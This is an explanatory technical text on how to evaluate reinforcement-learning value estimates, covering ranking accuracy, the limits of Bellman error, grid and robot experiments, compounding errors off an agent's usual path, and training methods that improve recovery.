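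Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs of actions that the estimates put in the right order. With two actions per state and no ties, it equals the share of states where the greedy action is optimal. With more actions, the two can differ. Suppose three actions are worth 9, 6 and −11, and their estimates are 9, −5 and 2. The best action ranks first, but the other two are in the wrong order, so only two of the three pairs are right. That error matters if the agent sometimes samples other actions, or if its first choice becomes unavailable.

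Ranking accuracy also depends on how hard the pairs of actions are to rank. When Choi and Xu tested critics on robot data, CQL and Cal-QL were about as good as RankQ at ranking successful actions above random or heavily altered ones. They did worse when the alternatives were only slightly altered or came from other states. A test with only random alternatives would have shown little of the difference between the methods.

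Ranking accuracy and the share of optimal choices count every mistake equally, but the value lost also reflects how large each mistake is. Choosing side in A loses 1, and choosing drop in D loses 18.

### Checking a critic for action chunks

*Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) checked a critic's rankings on simulated robot tasks. An action chunk is a sequence of actions that an agent plans together and carries out without replanning. The agent in this study plans up to ten actions, and its critic estimates the value of carrying out the first one, the first two, and so on, before planning again. After training, the agent carries out the number of actions with the highest estimate.

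To test the critic, the researchers sampled states that the trained agent visited and had the agent plan one full chunk of actions in each. Starting from the same state each time, they measured the average return from executing each possible length of the chunk and then following the agent's own policy. For each pair of lengths, they checked whether the critic gave the higher value to the length with the higher measured return.

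The accuracy score includes only pairs of lengths where the 95% confidence interval for the difference in returns excluded zero. When two lengths are equally good, chance decides which measured return is higher, so even a perfect critic would match the measured order only half the time. Without this rule, a perfect critic would score about 80% if 40% of the pairs were equally good.

| Task | Critic | Always prefer longer | Always prefer shorter |
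|---|---|---|---|
| Moving cubes with a robot arm | 87% ± 12 | 65% | 35% |
| Guiding a humanoid through a maze | 77% ± 13 | 44% | 56% |
| Solving a button puzzle | 91% ± 8 | 74% | 26% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over four training runs. The last two columns show how often a fixed preference that doesn't depend on the state would be right. In the button puzzle, always preferring the longer option is right 74% of the time, so the critic's 91% is less impressive than it would be against a 50% baseline. The critic is still more accurate than the better fixed preference on all three tasks.

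The results apply only to clear differences, because the rule leaves out close comparisons, which are usually the hardest to rank. The test also compares only lengths of a single planned chunk in states on the agent's usual path, so it doesn't cover other actions or states off that path. Adding 50 to every estimate wouldn't change the scores, so the test can't detect an error that shifts all the estimates equally.

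The agent's final success rate was higher on humanoid maze tasks than on cube tasks, averaging 82% and 67% over five tasks each, but its critic ranked more accurately on the cube task. This is weak evidence of a mismatch between success and ranking accuracy, because the ranking test used only one task of each kind and the confidence intervals are wide.

### Why Bellman error is a poor substitute

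Researchers who have only recorded data often can't run the agent to measure its true values. One alternative is the Bellman error, the difference between an estimate and the target calculated from the estimates for the next state:

Bellman error = Q(s, a) − E[ r + γQ(s′, a′) ]

Here a′ is the action that the policy takes in s′. If γ is below 1 and the Bellman error is zero for every state and action, every estimate equals the policy's true value. But if the Bellman error is small rather than zero, the estimates can be far from the true values.

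Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain this by writing each estimate as the true value plus an error Δ. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so they cancel out together with the reward:

Bellman error = Δ(s, a) − γE[ Δ(s′, a′) ]

If every estimate is 100 too high and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the Bellman error is only 100 − 99 = 1. Estimates that are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low can have a Bellman error of the same size, because the errors in the next states average out. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that at this discount factor, an average Bellman error of 1 can accompany an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

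Without discounting, a constant error in the value estimates can cancel out of the Bellman error. In the table of Q* plus 50, six of the eight entries have a Bellman error of 0. The other two, forward from C and drop from D, have a Bellman error of 50 because they end the episode, so no later estimate cancels the error. In the learned table, side has a Bellman error of only −1 in A, B and C, although its estimate is far from the true value by either standard.

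When data are missing, the Bellman error can also be 0 while value estimates are wrong. In the earlier example of learning from fixed recordings, the recordings contained no moves from D. The Bellman error was 0 on every recorded move, but the estimate for drop was 23 too high.

In 2022, Fujimoto and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on simulated robots. In one test, they recorded a single 1,000-step run of a well-trained policy for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and used three methods to learn the policy's values from it:

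| Training method | Average size of Bellman error | Average size of value error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the Bellman error directly | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, which holds the targets fixed during each update | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Fit the observed returns | 2.76 | 2.75 |

The method with the lowest Bellman error had the highest value error, even though no relevant transitions were missing.

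The researchers then trained value functions on data from noisier versions of the policy. On a humanoid robot, they minimised the Bellman error directly, first with data from the original policy and then with the noisiest data. The mean squared Bellman error fell from 1.11 to 0.07, but the value error rose from 6% to 63% of the average true value. A lower Bellman error usually meant a lower value error when the researchers compared value functions trained by the same method and measured the Bellman error on data from the policy itself.

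In 2023, Zitovsky and colleagues argued that Bellman error had performed badly partly because researchers had estimated it poorly. The usual estimate compares each Q-value with a single observed target, which adds the random variation in the targets to the mean squared error. When moving forward from A leads to D 10% of the time, a perfect estimate of the agent's own value therefore appears to have a mean squared error of 32.5, the same as when it was compared with single returns.

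Their solution is to train a second model to predict the average target, then compare the Q-values with its predictions on separate data. They used this to choose between trained Q-functions, with good results on tasks that included Atari games. They also proved a limit on the value error. If each action in each state makes up at least a share ψ of the data, and the Bellman error is measured exactly, then:

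value error ≤ Bellman error / ( √ψ · (1 − γ) )

Value error and Bellman error are both root mean squares over the data here, with value error measured against Q*. Even if the data covered eight entries equally, the upper bound on the value error at γ = 0.99 would be 283 times the Bellman error. Data from a successful agent that no longer explores don't meet the coverage condition at all, because they leave out the actions the agent doesn't take. Bellman error is therefore least informative about the value estimates for those actions, which task success doesn't test either.

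### Reporting success and value accuracy separately

To let readers judge success and value accuracy separately, a published result should state:

- the success rate, the starting states and the number of episodes;
- whether the true values are Q* or those of a particular policy, how the researchers found them, and the discount factor and sampling error;
- how the researchers chose and weighted the test states and actions, with separate results for actions the agent takes, untaken actions on its usual path, off-policy states and unreachable states;
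- the size of the value errors, how often the best action ranks first, and how much value the wrong choices lose;
- for ranking accuracy, how the researchers handled near-ties and how well a simple fixed rule does on the same pairs.

For the learned table, the mean squared errors for each group would be:

| Entries tested | Against Q* | Against the agent's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward in A, B and C | 0 | 0 |
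| Side in A, B and C | 36 | 144 |
| Return and drop in D | 102.5 | 102.5 |

The agent's success rate is 100% from A, B and C, and 0% from D.

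## What did a small grid experiment find?

Ramaswamy and Senanayake (2024), in *Towards Adapting Reinforcement Learning Agents to New Tasks*, trained a small network in eight ways and reported its success rate and value error each time. Their grid has only nine cells, so they could work out every optimal Q-value by hand.

### The grid and the eight training methods

The grid is three by three cells. The green goal is in one corner, a brown obstacle is next to it, and a red cell is in the middle of the opposite side. The other six cells are white. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and rewards are not discounted.

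| Event | Reward | Ends the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the green cell | +20 | yes |
| Reaching the red cell | −20 | yes |
| Leaving the grid | −100 | yes |
| Taking more than 10 steps | −100 | yes |
| Entering the brown cell | −5 | no |
| Entering a white cell | −1 | no |

If we ignore the step limit, the best action in each cell has these values:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
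| Top | green | 20 | 19 |
| Middle | 20 (brown) | 19 | red |
| Bottom | 17 | 18 | 17 |

An episode counts as a success if the agent reaches green without entering brown. From the bottom left corner, the short route through brown is worth 15 and the longer route around it is worth 17.

The network takes the agent's row and column as input, has one hidden layer of 512 units, and outputs four Q-values. During training, the agent took the action with the highest estimate ("own choices" in the table below), a random action, or the optimal action supplied by an expert. Some methods alternated between these. The eighth method, supervised learning, used no Q-learning and trained the network to name the expert's action. The results after 20,000 episodes were:

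| Training method | Success rate | Mean squared error, "optimal Q-states" | Mean squared error, all Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices | 86% | 38 | 1,047 |
| Random | 86% | 1,326 | 992 |
| Expert | 14% | 20 | 4,809 |
| Random + own | 43% | 400 | 594 |
| Random + expert | 86% | 438 | 769 |
| Own + expert | 100% | 0.0019 | 1,101 |
| Random + own + expert | 86% | 242 | 694 |
| Supervised learning | 100% | 5,791 | 4,974 |

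Alternating the agent's own choices with the expert's gave perfect success and almost no error on the optimal Q-states, but a large error overall. Mixing random moves with the agent's own choices gave the lowest overall error but a success rate of only 43%. Ramaswamy and Senanayake say that the agents all reached 100% success in longer runs with random exploration.

The most informative comparison is between training on expert moves alone and training on expert moves combined with the agent's own. With expert moves alone, the error on the optimal Q-states was fairly small, but the agent succeeded only 14% of the time. A network that gave every action in a cell the value of the best one would have an overall error of about 4,650 in this grid, close to the 4,809 reported. The network may therefore have learned that the cells were good without learning which moves were bad, as Kim and colleagues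 found with narrow data. When the agent also made its own choices, it could try the actions it overrated and correct its estimates.

### What the error figures measure

The term "optimal Q-states" could refer to the best action in each of the seven non-terminal cells, or only to the actions along one optimal path. The paper's text uses the phrase "truly optimal trajectory", which suggests a path, but its diagram marks the best action in every cell. If the first meaning is right, the error of 0.0019 shows that the agent values the best action accurately in all seven cells, but if the second is right, the error covers only the cells on the path.

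The success rates are also hard to interpret. The paper describes tests of 250 episodes but doesn't explain why the rates are all multiples of one seventh. Perhaps the agent started from each of the seven non-terminal cells, or perhaps there were seven training runs that each either succeeded or failed. Two methods scored 100%, which is hard to square with the first explanation because an episode that starts on brown would seem to count as a failure. In either case, the difference between 86% and 100% could be the result of a single cell or a single run.

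The overall error depends heavily on moves that leave the grid. The seven non-terminal cells have 28 pairs of cell and action, and 9 of them are exits worth −100. Valuing one exit at 0 adds 10,000/28, or about 357, to the mean squared error. Three such mistakes would account for nearly all of the most successful Q-learning method's error of 1,101. They would also be harmless, because the agent wouldn't choose an action it valued at 0 over one worth 17 or more. About 1.4 such mistakes would account for the difference between 1,101 and the lowest overall error, 594.

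The methods that used random moves would have tried every exit many times in 20,000 episodes on such a small grid, so untried exits can't explain their errors. With random moves alone, the error was larger on the optimal Q-states than overall. One possible cause is the update rule. *β-DQN* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes DQN as updating the estimate for the action the agent took. Ramaswamy and Senanayake describe an update that replaces the highest estimate in the state instead. If their program did this, a random step off the grid would pull the best action's value towards −100. But some of their later networks learned nearly all the Q-values well from random moves, which would be very difficult under that rule, so the description may contain a mistake.

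The step limit is another source of error. The network's input includes the agent's position but not the number of steps taken, so the same move from the same cell can bring a penalty of 1 early in an episode and 100 at the end.

The supervised-learning network outputs action labels, so its "value error" doesn't measure the accuracy of value estimates. Its 100% success rate shows only that the correct action had the highest output. Outputs of exactly 1 for the best action and 0 for the others would give errors of about 310 and 3,420, which don't match the reported numbers, so the network's outputs must have been on some other scale.

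Ramaswamy and Senanayake warn that an agent with poor value estimates away from the optimal path may make compounding mistakes once it leaves that path. They cite other work for this claim and don't test it. If their success rates come from seven starting cells, the agent trained on both its own choices and the expert's succeeded from all seven, despite its overall error of 1,101.

### Swapping the goal

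Ramaswamy and Senanayake then swapped the rewards for green and red and retrained two networks on the new task. One was the supervised network, and the other started with accurate Q-values for every cell and action in the original task. They don't explain how they obtained the second network, whose values were more accurate than those of any Q-learning network in the first experiment.

The table gives the number of episodes each network took to settle at 100% success, and its overall mean squared error after retraining:

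| Retraining method | Episodes, from labels | Episodes, from accurate Q-values | Error, from labels | Error, from accurate Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices | stuck at 23% | stuck at 0% | 5,186 | 2,496 |
| Random | 7,220 | 9,390 | 259 | 13 |
| Expert | stuck at 22% | stuck at 0% | 4,232 | 755 |
| Random + own | 9,110 | 4,670 | 327 | 74 |
| Random + expert | 5,680 | 11,780 | 211 | 11 |
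| Own + expert | 3,320 | 1,590 | 1,823 | 528 |
| Random + own + expert | did not settle | 3,890 | 3,704 | 206 |
| Supervised learning | 1,300 | 60 | 5,662 | 3,233 |

The table doesn't support, as a general claim, the abstract's statement that agents adapt more quickly when their starting values are more accurate. Both networks reached 100% with five of the methods, and the one with accurate values was faster with three and slower with two. Leaving out supervised learning, it was faster with two and slower with two, and took slightly longer on average (6,858 episodes against 6,333). The network with accurate values also succeeded with one method where the label network never settled, but it was stuck at 0% with two others where the label network reached 22% or 23%. The paper's discussion describes the episode counts as "generally similar". The paper doesn't report the spread between runs,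 so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Accurate values from an old task can make a new goal harder to learn. In the original task, entering red was worth −20, so a network with accurate values starts the new task with a low estimate for the move it now needs. An agent that tries only the moves it chooses itself may never enter red, and so never discover that the move is now worth 20.

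The network with accurate values ended with a lower overall error in all eight pairs. Much of this advantage existed before retraining began. Only five of the 28 optimal values change by more than 3 when the goal is swapped, and all nine exits are still worth −100. Without retraining, the old optimal values would have a mean squared error of about 287 on the new task, which is lower than six of the label network's eight errors.

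When retraining used both the agent's own choices and expert choices, its success rate on the new task rose to 100%, but the overall error in its value estimates also rose, from about 287 to 528.

The experiment included no network trained from random parameters on the new task, so it can't show that retraining saves time. The new goal may also be easier to find, because three cells lead to it, whereas only two led to the old one and one of those was brown. The label network differs from the accurate one in the kind and scale of its outputs as well as in accuracy, so comparing the two can't show whether accuracy itself helps. A network that ranked actions correctly but had inaccurate Q-values would show this, but the experiment didn't include one.

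A more recent robot study makes the missing comparison, though without changing the task. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) paired the same pretrained policy with either a pretrained Q-function or a random one. On six simulated robot-arm tasks, pretraining the Q-function helped little or not at all, and on several it slowed learning. They argue that the pretrained Q-function estimates the values of the old policy, while fine-tuning needs those of a better one. They also found that a Q-function trained on data from a single policy gave nearly the same value to every action in a state. Collecting the early data with several different policies raised performance by an average of 26% over ordinary pretraining.

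When the task does change, earlier training can make the new task harder to learn, an effect called negative transfer. *Reset & Distill* (2024) trained agents on three robot tasks in a row, found that performance on the second dropped dramatically, and attributed the drop to negative transfer.

### Crossing a road

Ramaswamy and Senanayake tried the same idea on a simulated car that has to cross a lane of traffic. The car can stop or go, and it should cross only through a gap of at least 80 pixels. The reward is 3,000 for a safe crossing, -9,500 for a collision or a crossing through a smaller gap, and -20,000 for waiting too long. The network receives 16 inputs, including the positions of up to ten other cars.

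Q-learning, alternating between random and expert episodes, took 1.5 million episodes to exceed 75% success. A supervised network reached 100% in fewer than 10,000 episodes, but it had access to the expert's action in every possible state.

For the new task, the smallest safe gap was 120 pixels. During retraining, the Q-learning network's success rate rose above 90% almost immediately. The supervised network's varied much more and didn't settle at 100% in the same number of episodes.

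This is stronger evidence that starting from a Q-learning network helps further Q-learning than that accurate values help. Nobody measured the true values in this world, and Ramaswamy and Senanayake expect many of the network's values away from the optimal path to be drastically wrong. The supervised network also had to switch from producing action labels to estimating returns in the thousands. The new task was only a small change, and one of the network's 16 inputs was already useful for it because it indicated whether there was a gap of 120 pixels. The paper doesn't report how well either network did on the new task before retraining, or how long a new network would have taken to learn it.

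### Two cleaner grid comparisons

The five-by-five grid in *Q-Learning Lab* avoids several of these problems because Jueng used a table instead of a network and knew the optimal values almost exactly. On average, the greedy action was optimal in 98.5% of the grid's 20 non-terminal cells, so three of the ten runs had one wrong cell and the other seven had none. The largest error in a state's value averaged 0.34. Ramaswamy and Senanayake's grid was smaller, so the large errors that remained in their randomly exploring agents probably came from the network or its training, not from too little exploration.

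Jueng's agents succeeded much sooner than they became completely accurate. In 600-episode runs separate from the accuracy test, they learned to get the best possible return from the start state with exploration rates of 5%, 30% and 100%. In the accuracy test, three of the ten runs still had a wrong greedy action in at least one state after 50,000 episodes.

Jueng also showed why behaviour alone can be misleading. The pit is the best destination only when its reward exceeds about 7.8, so the agents that walked into it were wrong when it was worth 5 and right when it was worth 20. Distinguishing the two cases requires a comparison with the optimal values.

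Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, separated three questions on larger grids: whether the agent finds a path to the goal, whether that path is optimal, and whether the value of every state is optimal. They ran Q-learning 100 times at each exploration rate, for up to 1,000 episodes per run. In one representative grid without chance, the results were:

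| Share of exploratory moves | Average time until the start state's value was optimal | Runs in which every state's value became optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17 s | 0% |
| 50% | 0.25 s | 0% |
| 75% | 0.35 s | 76% |
| 90% | 0.49 s | 100% |
| 100% | 1.28 s | 100% |

With less exploration, the agent learned the correct value of the start state sooner but left other values wrong. Georgiev and colleagues recommend no exploration if the only aim is to find an optimal path in a deterministic world.

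That advice becomes risky when moves can fail. In a version of the same grid where 0.1% of moves went wrong, agents trained without exploration still learned the right value for the start state in every run. Their shortest route to the goal took 64 steps, but their longest took 27,731, presumably because a failed move had put an agent somewhere its values were wrong. With 25% exploration, there was still no run in which the values of all states became optimal, but the longest route was only 66 steps.

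## What happens when the agent leaves its usual path?

The agent with the learned table reaches the goal from A every time, but only because its moves never fail. Suppose each forward move has a 10% chance of taking the agent to D instead. The agent drops into the pit whenever it lands in D, so it reaches the goal only if all three forward moves work. Its success rate falls from 100% to 0.9³, or 72.9%. On a path of 20 moves with the same risk, the success rate would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

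With correct estimates in D, the agent would return to B after each slip and try again. It would reach the goal with probability 1, including on the longer path, and the slips would only delay it. Its average return would be 6.3, compared with 1.6 for the agent with the learned table, although the two act identically in A, B and C. Even an agent that chose its action in D by tossing a coin would succeed 85% of the time.

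### How one slip leads to more errors

The pit ends the episode, but in most tasks an agent that leaves its path has to keep choosing actions. Suppose D leads to a long corridor instead of the pit, and the agent's estimates rank the corridor above the way back. After a slip, the agent enters the corridor. It has never visited those states either, so their estimates are also left over from the start of training, and it may well go deeper. If it turns round, it comes back to D, where the same wrong ranking takes it into the corridor again. Researchers use the term compounding for this pattern, in which one error puts the agent in a state where further errors are more likely.

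If its estimates don't change, this agent wastes the rest of the episode after a single slip. In longer episodes, it has more chances to slip and wastes more steps each time. Suppose the chance of slipping is 1 in 1,000 per step. The agent then spends an average of about 4.9 steps off the path in a 100-step episode and 18.8 in a 200-step episode, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the wasted steps. If the agent always got back within three steps, the averages would be only about 0.3 and 0.6.

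### Bounds from imitation learning

The best-known results on compounding come from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's loss can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Then:

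learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 10, about twice the cost in the corridor example. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that the extra cost grows as T² in some problems.

The square appears because ε describes only the expert's states. After the learner's first mistake, it may see things that appear nowhere in the expert's recordings, and nothing limits how often it errs there. The bound improves if ε is instead the learner's error rate in the states that the learner itself visits:

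learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof sums the cost of each wrong action over the states the learner visits, as the performance difference lemma does.

The size of u depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. In the four-state world without slips, going sideways costs an expert 1, 2 or 3, depending on the state, but dropping into the pit costs 18 because there is no way out. If mistakes are permanent, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost again grows quadratically with T.

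To get a low error rate in its own states, a learner needs corrective data. Ross and colleagues collect it with a method called DAgger:

1. Train a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat from step 2.

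After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies the uTε bound plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the states collected over all the rounds. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that every algorithm has quadratic growth on some problem, even if it can query the expert during training. The two results are compatible because, in the worst problems, the agent can't return to its usual path after leaving it.

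These bounds apply to greedy value agents only by analogy. They are stated in terms of wrong actions, and a value error doesn't always cause one. A value-learning agent also has no expert to copy. It trains on states it reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes, so it already gets some of the data that DAgger collects deliberately.

The slips in the four-state world, by contrast, come from the environment. An expert in that world would slip too, so its recordings would show how to return from D. The agent with the learned table fails because it trained without slips and then acted in a world with them, and neither bound covers such a change. The performance difference lemma does apply, and all of the agent's loss comes from its visits to D.

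### One filled segment in Amidar

In 2018, Witty and colleagues tested trained neural-network agents in states off their usual path. The agents had learned the Atari game Amidar from screen images, using an improved version of Double DQN, and every game had begun from the same position. The researchers used off-policy states, which another player could reach, and unreachable states, which they made by editing the game.

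One edit filled in a single line segment before play began. The player's task is to fill in segments, so this put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by a factor of about ten. In the main tests, which filled one to four segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still, and games often ended before it completed a single segment.

Filling some segments in advance or randomizing the starting positions did not make the game much harder. Agents trained on those versions earned 77% and 90%, respectively, of what the original agent earned in the normal game. The agent trained without enemies earned only 14%, so its score is not a useful guide to how much reward was available in that version.

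In the normal game, the agent's value estimates were close to the returns it collected, with small errors in both directions. In off-policy and unreachable states, the estimates were always too high. Across the tests, rewards tended to be lower when value errors were larger, and Witty and colleagues concluded that how well the agent chooses actions is related to how well it judges a state's value.

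That relationship comes partly from how the researchers measured it. They defined value error as the estimate minus the return the agent then collects, so a bad choice lowers the return and raises the error even if the estimate stays the same. In the learned table, the highest estimate in D is 2. The agent drops into the pit and gets −11, so the estimate is 13 too high. If it had returned to B, it would have got 7, and the same estimate would have been 5 too low. Witty and colleagues also divided each error by the reward collected in that test, which makes errors look larger when rewards are low. The overestimation is real, but the strength of the correlation is weak evidence that wrong values caused the bad play.

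### Taking over from another agent

A state that is unfamiliar to one agent can be routine for another. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) used this to find fair test states without editing the environment. They trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots, ten for each combination of robot and training method. Each agent then had to take over from the others partway through a run.

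For each agent, the researchers recorded 200 runs, kept the 100 with the highest returns, and picked five states from each run. Another agent started from each of these states and passed if it kept the robot from falling for the next 500 steps. The original agent had gone on to do well from each state, so success was possible from all of them.

The failure rates below are for agents taking over from others trained with the same method. The methods are the actor-critic algorithms SAC, TD3 and PPO, and a version of PPO designed to withstand small disturbances in the agent's observations.

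| Robot | SAC: normal / takeover | TD3: normal / takeover | PPO: normal / takeover | Hardened PPO: normal / takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% / 38.0% | 0.6% / 60.5% | 3.9% / 81.6% | 0.1% / 77.0% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.8% / 26.9% | 0.3% / 36.9% | 0.0% / 70.1% | 0.6% / 76.2% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.4% / 32.6% | 0.5% / 19.8% | 0.9% / 56.5% | 0.0% / 39.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.6% / 2.7% | 1.1% / 10.0% | 1.0% / 3.5% | 1.3% / 3.8% |

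PPO agents controlling the humanoid fell in 3.9% of normal tests and in 81.6% of tests that began in another PPO agent's states. Takeover failure rates were much lower for Ant, at 10% or less. The four-legged robot is hard to knock over, so an agent can make several poor choices and still recover, as the bound with a small u would suggest.

Each agent had learned to balance with its upper body fixed in its own posture. When Lan and colleagues plotted the states of six humanoid agents, the states of different agents hardly overlapped, even for agents trained with the same method. An agent that takes over has to move from the other agent's posture to its own without falling. Most failures came early. When SAC agents took over the humanoid from each other, 21% had fallen within 50 steps, 31% within 100 and 38% within 500.

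Agents varied widely around these averages. The 38.0% for SAC has a standard deviation of 33.9 percentage points, even though nearly all the agents did well in normal tests.

### Do the values give a warning?

If value estimates fall when an agent is in trouble, someone could use them to stop it or to call for help. Lan and colleagues checked this for SAC. The table gives the average Q-value of the action the agent chose, when it took over from other SAC agents:

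| Robot | The agent's own states | Takeover states where it kept going | Takeover states where it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 590 | 305 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 522 | 394 | 298 |
| Hopper | 363 | 355 | 337 |

The estimates were lower in unfamiliar states, and lowest in those that led to a fall, so a low estimate was a warning sign. But for the humanoid, the standard deviations in the two takeover columns are 182 and 136, so no single threshold would separate the states cleanly. For the hopper, the estimates for states that led to a fall and those that didn't differ by only 18.

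The same experiment doesn't show how accurate the estimates were. Lan and colleagues list the estimates beside the actual returns, which averaged 319 when the humanoid fell and 2,733 when it didn't. But those returns are undiscounted sums over at most 500 steps, whereas the Q-values are discounted. No fixed factor converts one into the other, because the ratio depends on how long the agent lasts. SAC's Q-values also include a bonus for varied behaviour, which the returns leave out.

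This doesn't conflict with the overestimation in Amidar. A drop in the estimate from 100 to 50 is a warning, but 50 is still much too high if the agent then collects only 5.

Other agents' values give no such warning. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) tested conservative Q-learning (CQL) agents in a simulated roundabout with combinations of objects that had never appeared together in training. The Q-function gave these states about the same values as familiar ones. CQL's penalty lowers the values of unfamiliar actions in recorded states but does not lower the values of unfamiliar states. More exploration would not have helped, because the agent could not reach the new combinations during training.

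### Do wrong values cause the wrong choices?

Neither the Amidar experiments nor the relay tests show whether value errors caused the agents to fail. The Amidar agent chose actions by comparing Q-values, so it must have ranked some actions wrongly when it stood still. But Witty and colleagues measured errors in state values, and an agent can overestimate a state's value while ranking its actions correctly. In the relay tests, the actors ran without their critics, so the critics' errors could have contributed to the falls only during training.

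Poor value estimates and poor choices may instead share a cause, such as a network that has learned to ignore something important. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives the example of a corridor with a key near its left end and a door at its right end. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't, and each step gives -0.01. Every training episode starts to the left of the middle, and a good agent fetches the key before it goes to the door. Whenever it gets near the door, it already has the key, so it can ignore the key there and choose its actions from its position alone.

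Suau calculated the values next to the door for a policy that takes the best action 90% of the time. Under that policy, the agent has the key in 99.9% of its visits there, so averaging over those visits gives the estimates in the last row:

| Next to the door | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| True value with the key | 0.95 | 1 |
| True value without the key | 0.76 | 0 |
| Estimate from position alone | 0.95 | 1.00 |

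If the agent starts next to the door without the key, its estimate for going right is too high by 1, and it goes right when it should go left. Both errors occur because the agent ignores whether it has the key. Correcting the value of that state alone would fix this one choice, but the agent would still be unable to tell whether it has the key.

*Bad Habits* (2023) introduced the term "policy confounding" for this problem, in which an agent that always follows the same route creates correlations that hold only on that route. The Amidar results fit this explanation. The agent played worst in the states whose representations in its network's last layer were least like those of the training data. These unfamiliar representations could distort both its value estimates and its choices.

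The form of the learning signal can make such habits more or less likely. Suau trained agents on three small grids, using either Q-values or advantages to adjust the policy. All the agents did well from their normal start, but only those trained on advantages also did well when forced off their usual route. In the corridor, going right without the key has a Q-value of 0, so that failure doesn't change the policy when updates use Q-values. Going right has an advantage of −0.994 without the key and 0.006 with it, so when updates use advantages, the rare failure has a far larger effect than each of the many successes.

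PPO normally uses advantages, but most versions rescale them in each batch of data. In Suau's tests, this rescaling removed the benefit of using advantages, which may be why standard PPO agents have had trouble off their usual routes. Suau designed the analysis around grids that expose the problem and draws no conclusion about larger tasks.

### Practice from other starting points

An agent can learn what to do off its usual path if some training episodes begin there. Suppose an agent with the learned table and a step size of 1 starts an episode in D. It drops into the pit and learns that dropping is worth −11. The next time it starts in D, it returns to B and learns that returning is worth 7. After these two episodes, it can recover from any slip, and its success rate with slips rises from 72.9% to 100%.

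Random opening moves are an easy way to vary where an agent starts. Witty and colleagues trained one Amidar agent with 50 random actions at the beginning of each episode. It earned almost twice as much as the original agent in all the edited games and in positions taken from human players, and it did better in every other test. When the researchers shifted an enemy along its track, it earned nearly as much as an agent trained entirely on that change. Halving the size of the network's fully connected layers also helped, but less. An agent trained until its score stopped rising did slightly worse outside its usual path than one whose training stopped early.

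*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) replaced random opening moves with a separate exploring agent. At the start of each episode, this agent ignores the task and looks for unfamiliar states. After a random number of steps, the main agent takes over and trains only on what happens from then on. In the first results on 16 Procgen video games, scores on new levels seemed to improve in three games and get worse in two, with no clear difference in the other 11. The researchers suspected that their exploring agent wasn't finding interesting enough states.

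In a follow-up study, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) measured value accuracy directly, using a grid of four connected rooms small enough for them to calculate the optimal value of every state. They trained DQN agents on 200 layouts and tested them on 200 others with new combinations of doorways and goal. Adding some random moves to the training data left performance on the training layouts almost unchanged and slightly improved it on new ones, but raised the average value error over all the states the agent could reach.

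This happens because bootstrapping uses the estimate for the action the agent would normally take next, but an exploring agent often takes a different action, so that estimate goes untested. Explore-Go avoids the problem by letting the main agent act normally from the new state, so that it tests its own choices. In the four-room grid, this method had a lower value error than ordinary DQN and did better on new layouts. Agents that explored more throughout training visited a larger share of states and actions, but they had less accurate values and did worse on new layouts than Explore-Go. Weltevrede and colleagues say these results don't prove that the more accurate values caused the better performance, since Explore-Go also changes which states the agent trains on.

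In a simulator that can return to a saved state, an agent doesn't need to find its way to a new starting point. Lan and colleagues used this for a method called self-trajectory augmentation, which starts about 90% of training runs from states the agent visited earlier in training. As the agent's behaviour changes during training, its old states come to resemble those of a different agent. The method works as follows:

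1. Save a state if the rewards over the next 50 steps were among the best 75% in the latest round of training.
2. To start a new run, pick five saved states that still meet the standard.
3. Start from the one whose chosen action has the lowest Q-value, and continue for 100 steps.

Step 3 uses the warning in SAC's value estimates to find states where the agent needs practice. With five candidate states, the agent's failure rate when it took over the humanoid from other SAC agents fell from 38.0% to 5.8%. Starting practice from a random saved state reduced the rate only to 19.7%.

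The researchers tested SAC agents on three robots, having them take over control from agents trained with each of four methods. In nine of these twelve settings, self-trajectory augmentation cut SAC's failure rate to less than a third. Normal performance was as good as before or slightly better, with the same number of training steps. The improved agents still failed in 25.2% of tests when they took over the humanoid from agents trained with the hardened version of PPO.

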